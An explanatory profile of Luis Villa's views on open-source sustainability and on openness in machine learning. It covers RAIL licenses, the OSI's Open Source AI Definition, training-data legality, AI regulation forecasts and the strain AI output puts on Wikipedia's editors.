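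His interviewer, Katherine Druckman, wondered whether big industry foundations had already solved part of the problem. She wasn't worried about Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, because it had a well-organized foundation and plenty of contributors. Villa thought it was dangerous to take that for granted. Companies had recently closed many of the offices that managed their open-source work, and he said money disappears quickly when the people paying can't see what it buys. Tidelift faced the same risk because it also depended on large companies continuing to pay.

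People in open source had talked for years about how to find "the next maintainer" for a project. In the year before the interview, Villa changed his mind about this and came to consider it a stopgap. Some of this code will run in spacecraft and embedded devices for decades, and replacing one overworked person with another leaves a project just as fragile. This is already a problem, because most maintainers, he said, can't go on vacation.

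Villa wanted maintainers to work as groups. A single company's software might depend on several hundred Python maintainers who work on closely related packages but don't see themselves as a collective. If Tidelift only collected money and passed it on to each of them separately, he said, "that's a failure for us." As a co-founder, he had an interest in convincing companies that maintainers needed to be paid. But this remark is more persuasive than most of the case for Tidelift, because it set a standard that the company could not meet through payments alone.

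### Sonar and the boards

SonarSource, usually called Sonar, bought Tidelift in 2024. Sonar's products check code for errors and security holes, while Tidelift had dealt with the outside packages that code depends on. Villa moved to Sonar, where he is vice president of legal for product and policy. His work there includes advising the AI team, according to LexLab, the law and technology center at UC Law San Francisco where he is a research fellow. He also teaches in the school's technology and innovation law program as an adjunct professor.

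He sits on the board of Creative Commons, the nonprofit whose licenses Wikipedia and many artists use to share their work. Creative Commons announced his appointment together with those of Marta Belcher and James Grimmelmann. He told Intel that part of the appeal was getting to talk to artists and poets. He is also on the board of OpenET, which uses satellite data to estimate how much water evaporates from fields and other land in the western United States. He had earlier advised the project informally.

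## What does he think openness means for machine learning?

For years Villa paid little attention to machine learning. Training a model cost so much that he could not see how volunteers would take part. In 2022 companies and research groups began publishing large models that anyone could download, and Villa, then at Tidelift, started a newsletter about them called *Open(ish) Machine Learning News*.

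A machine-learning model learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

In the newsletter's founding essay, quoted in Open Education Global's *Tagged Cooltech*, Villa called "open" a shortcut for "a mix of values, rules, and techniques". The shortcut lets people with slightly different ideas work together, but it also causes fights when they discover the differences. He expected machine learning to bring a new wave of people who would redefine the word for themselves, and he didn't want to spend his life policing it, so he used "open(ish)".

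He thought the old meaning of openness would partly change, for several reasons. The web had mostly made it easier to consume and share things, while machine learning would make it easier to create them, so software would have a different role in society. Regulators were taking more interest in machine learning than in any earlier kind of software. And many people in AI cared a great deal about ethics and openly rejected the freedom to run a program for any purpose, including racist ones. Open-source developers had taken that freedom for granted for decades, and Villa thought they would now at least have to argue for it.

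He proposed judging projects by four values. Easy entry means an interested stranger can turn up and do something useful. Governance means outsiders have some say, even if only the right to fork the project. Legibility means users, governments and the people a system affects can understand it. He preferred this word to "transparency" because people often confuse publishing something with making it readable. The fourth value is ethical outcomes, though he thought it plausible that open software did more good than harm even when it sometimes helped bad people.

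Villa, who had spent two years drafting a license, also thought the open-source community had been wrong to treat licensing as the only right way to pass on a community's norms. He took some of the blame in October 2022 on an OSI panel, *How can the society as a whole maintain control of AI systems?* He said lawyers like him had taught programmers to use copyright licenses to control what people did with their work, and the community was now "running into the limits of that."

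In January 2023 he added a section about power to the essay. A friend had asked him how machine learning would affect power in the industry, and he realized his first draft didn't contain the word. Many people had joined open source to challenge big companies and were surprised when it often made those companies stronger. He now thought any discussion of openness was incomplete if it didn't consider power.

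Villa's four values are more useful for examining a project than for deciding whether it is open, because he gave no way to weigh them against each other. If a company publishes a model's weights but keeps its training data secret, outsiders can easily build on the model but can't learn much about where its answers come from. A corporate lawyer or a regulator still needs to know whether that model counts as open.

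### Training is not compiling

In November 2022 Villa gave a talk, *Open(ish) ML*, to lawyers at the Linux Foundation, an industry group that hosts many large open-source projects. On one slide he asked whether the technology was open and answered "I don't care." On another he wrote that the world's best crafters of square pegs were on the call.

He started with a comparison the lawyers knew. A programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into software a computer can run. To change the software, the programmer edits the source and compiles it again. In machine learning, developers gather a huge amount of data, convert it into numbers and train a model on it. So the data looks like source code, and the model like the compiled program.

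Villa thought the comparison between training a model and compiling software failed. "Training is definitely not compiling," he wrote, and data and models are not code. A software project can start with a few hundred lines and grow as people add to it, but a model needs all its data at once. He called three terabytes a moderate amount and said people in the field considered Wikipedia a small data set. Developers were also finding it easier to modify a finished model directly, whereas hardly anyone edits a compiled program.

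The GPL defines source code as the preferred form for making changes, but nobody could say with confidence what that form was for a model. Villa therefore wanted to ask "is what open?" instead of "is it open?", and to consider the data, the training code and the model separately.

### Criminal law in an appendix

A group of AI researchers had already written the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). According to Responsible AI Licenses' *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, such a license forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes the work on to impose at least the same prohibitions. It borrows copyleft's mechanism but uses it to spread restrictions. Two of the best-known public models, the image generator Stable Diffusion and the text model BLOOM, came out under RAIL licenses in 2022.

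RAIL-M, the version for models, lists its forbidden uses in an appendix that each project can rewrite. GitLab's *RAIL-M is an imperfectly good start for AI model licenses* (2023) gives typical examples, including medical advice, harassment and law enforcement. These restrictions break the OSI's definition of open source, which requires a license to allow every field of use.

Villa reviewed the licenses on Tidelift's blog in the fall of 2022. The copy now on Sonar's website has no byline, but its author claims to have written an earlier article on what makes a license succeed, and Villa signed that article, *So you want to write a successful license*. His November slides also link to the review.

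He thought RAIL might be the most important license of the next three to five years, however well or badly it was written. Lawyers had to learn the GPL because of Linux, and they could have to learn RAIL because of Stable Diffusion. But in his slides he criticized the attempt to jam "criminal law, tort law, and human rights law into a one-page appendix." (Tort law covers civil wrongs such as negligence.) Statutes on these subjects run to hundreds of pages for good reason, and he expected a one-page version to forbid both too much and too little.

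He also doubted that the people who most needed restricting would obey a license. A ban on medical advice would probably have some effect on a hospital, which has a compliance team, but serial harassers don't read license agreements. On the OSI panel he said he had often had to explain that licenses work best against large organizations with legal departments, and poorly against individual bad actors.

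Villa also questioned whether copyright covers a model at all. A person makes some creative choices in training one, but the result is a mass of numbers that no human can read. He wrote that if someone accused him of violating a model's license, his first defense would probably be that he didn't need a license.

Even a valid license on a model might not bind a rich company for long. When hundreds of people have written a copyleft program together, no single company can easily rewrite it, so all of them have to respect the license. But a company with enough money and the training code can train a new model from scratch, which the old license doesn't cover.

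Another clause let a model's creator update the model remotely and required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Villa called this clause in some ways the most radical. Many businesses would find it harder to accept than the ethical rules, because it gave an outsider control over their running systems.

He still did not want open-source people to dismiss RAIL. Real communities were forming around these models, and he considered the licenses open in several everyday senses. He suggested that the drafters require transparency, which would help regulators, instead of trying to regulate through the license.

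Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, one of the drafters, was on the same OSI panel. He agreed that a license could never control everything that happened to a model, but thought it worthwhile to deter even a small share of misuse. He wasn't worried about copyright, because developers treated a license as a "social institution" and didn't ask whether copyright applied. Danish Contractor, another RAIL author, said on a different panel, *Focusing on legal aspects of AI*, that researchers had always released code, data and models under licenses. Anyone who questioned that practice for models, he argued, would have to question it across the software industry.

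Villa and Contractor met again in a 2023 OSI webinar, with Daniel McDuff and Jenny Lee. The OSI's summary, *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, traces RAIL to worries about AI released without ethical safeguards and to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited the data of millions of Facebook users. Some people wanted to reserve "open source" for software without use restrictions and call software with them "responsible source", though the summary doesn't attribute that proposal to any one speaker.

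The RAIL paper had a fair answer on deterrence, and Villa could hardly object to treating a license as a social institution, since he judged openness partly by whether real communities formed. Its answer on vagueness was weaker, because a hospital's lawyers may want to comply with a one-line ban and still not know what it covers. Routinely attaching licenses to models also does not create a copyright in them.

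Villa's forecast for RAIL was half right. MIT Technology Review's *The tech industry can't agree on what open-source AI means* (2024) cites an analysis by Contractor and colleagues, who found RAIL licenses on 28 percent of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Google took a similar approach in its Gemma license. But ordinary open-source licenses remained popular. In the OSI's survey of model licenses, *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), Apache 2.0 was the most common OSI-approved license, followed by MIT.

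### Who gets to define it?

By March 2024 Villa was less relaxed about definitions. He told MIT Technology Review that some experimentation was inevitable and probably good, but he worried about a growing number of incompatible "open-ish" licenses, which would prevent developers from combining each other's models and hurt small players most. He had raised the same problem in his RAIL review, asking whether anyone could chain together two models with different appendices. At the time he also warned against standardizing too early.

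Now he wanted the community to agree quickly on one standard. Otherwise, he said, "Mark Zuckerberg is going to tell us all what he thinks 'open' means." Zuckerberg's company, Meta, was calling its Llama 2 model open source although the license restricted its use. Villa didn't envy the OSI. It had written its software definition with plenty of time and little outside attention, but now big companies and regulators were watching.

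The OSI published *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* (OSAID) on October 28, 2024. It requires a developer to release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, on terms that the OSI approves. The developer can describe the training data instead of releasing it, but the description must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must also cover the data that the developer can't share, and list where to get the data that is public or for sale.

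A hospital that trains a model on its patients' records can keep those records secret and still call the model open source if it publishes the code, the weights and a thorough description of the records.

Bradley Kuhn, of the nonprofit Software Freedom Conservancy, objected the same week in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (2024). He wrote that the OSI's idea of open source now differed in significant ways from that of most software freedom advocates. His main complaint was that the public can't reproduce the work without the training data. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024), called the definition "terrible", arguing that the training data is a neural network's source code.

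Two years earlier, Villa had rejected the idea that data is source code. But his argument doesn't justify the OSI's position. Even if he is right, people may need the data to find out why a model is biased or to build a better one.

The OSI's chair, Tracy Hinds, said in *The Open Source AI Definition* (Gall, 2024) that the aim was to "drive a stake in the ground" so that industry, researchers and policymakers had something to work with. The OSI's executive director, Maffulli, gave more specific reasons in a January 2025 talk, *What is Open Source AI*: companies were calling restricted systems open source, and governments were starting to regulate. The think tank Open Future, in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), thought the text was most valuable for its clear stance on what is not open source AI, and agreed that data was still contentious.

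Villa had asked for a single standard, but it is unclear what he thought of the final text. He came closest to judging it in September 2024, a month before its release, when he discussed training data in RedMonk's *Luis Villa on the AI Compliance Dumpster Fire*.

### Data that nobody may share

Villa told RedMonk that open-source developers weren't used to the idea that sharing their source might be illegal. Exceptions such as encryption had been rare. Publishing training data could violate privacy law, copyright, or a contract with whoever supplied the data. This is probably the best argument for the OSI's compromise, although Villa didn't present it as one.

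Copying the data raises the question of fair use. US law gives judges four factors to weigh, including harm to the market for the original, and lets them consider others. Villa's cynical version, which he admitted was oversimplified, was "does the judge like this use?" In the 2000s judges liked search engines, and Google won case after case. It copied the web without asking, but websites could opt out, and its search results sent readers to them.

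He thought the same copying looked much worse when a company used it to train AI. The systems made things up, made rich companies richer, and threatened the people who wrote the web pages. He had recently seen an AI answer from Google that matched the top search result exactly, so nobody needed to click on the page. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had just told Stanford students, in Villa's paraphrase, to grab all the data and let the lawyers figure it out later. Villa said that advice would have been uncontroversial twenty years earlier, and that the culture was probably better off because Google had followed it. But he said people in Silicon Valley still saw themselves as "80 pound weaklings" even though they had become very powerful.

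He was firmest about government benefits. He had read that either Nevada or Arizona, he wasn't sure which, would test AI for accepting or rejecting welfare applications. He said no government should let people's livelihoods depend on the output of a language model. He was probably thinking of Nevada, which planned to have AI draft recommendations on unemployment appeals for a human official to review. Villa also suggested that the practice was already illegal in the EU, but this is overstated. The EU's AI Act classes such systems as high-risk and allows them under conditions that include human oversight, though EU data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions.

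### Three forecasts

A year before the RedMonk interview, Villa made several predictions for OpenUK, a British group that promotes open technology. In *AI and Open*, Villa (2023) wrote that the cost of training was falling from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of thousands, even for large models. New techniques also let people do some kinds of training on a desktop computer. A few years earlier, he would have said that meaningfully open AI would never happen.

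He was right about adapting models, which is now routine for small teams and hobbyists. Building a leading model from scratch is still far beyond them. The Chinese company DeepSeek impressed the industry in December 2024 when it put the cost of its V3 model's final training run at about $5.6 million, which excluded earlier research. Costs have fallen enough for outsiders to take part, but mostly by building on models that a few companies choose to release. The Open Source Initiative found in 2025 that few developers start from scratch, so the most popular models have an outsized influence on everyone else's.

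Villa also expected regulation to move "surprisingly quickly". The EU passed the AI Act in 2024 but has been slower to apply it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems, and the EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, although a new EU product liability law covers software.

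His third forecast was that open models would have an advantage because regulators wanted transparency, particularly about training data. The AI Act does excuse some open-source models from part of its paperwork. But a developer qualifies by publishing the weights and some technical information under an open license, and doesn't have to publish the data. Companies can therefore get much of the benefit without the kind of openness Villa had in mind.

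### Wikipedia's editors

In the OpenUK piece, Villa also worried about the volunteers whose work trains the models. Communities like Wikipedia had shown they could produce excellent public data, which gave them a standing in AI policy that they lacked elsewhere in technology. But they were "totally unprepared" to keep harmful material out of AI systems. Companies with proprietary models paid large teams in places like Kenya to do this traumatic work, and open projects had no equivalent.

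On April 12, after a day of talking to Wikipedians about AI, Villa (2026) posted on Mastodon that volunteer editors were experiencing it as "an outright high-volume assault." He distinguished this from the milder complaint of people who had tried AI in 2024 and found it bad. He said people building AI tools for Wikipedia's editors "have to grapple with that." Editors can't escape AI by declining to use it, because anyone can paste its output into Wikipedia. Easy entry, one of the values in Villa's founding essay, leaves the encyclopedia exposed to this.
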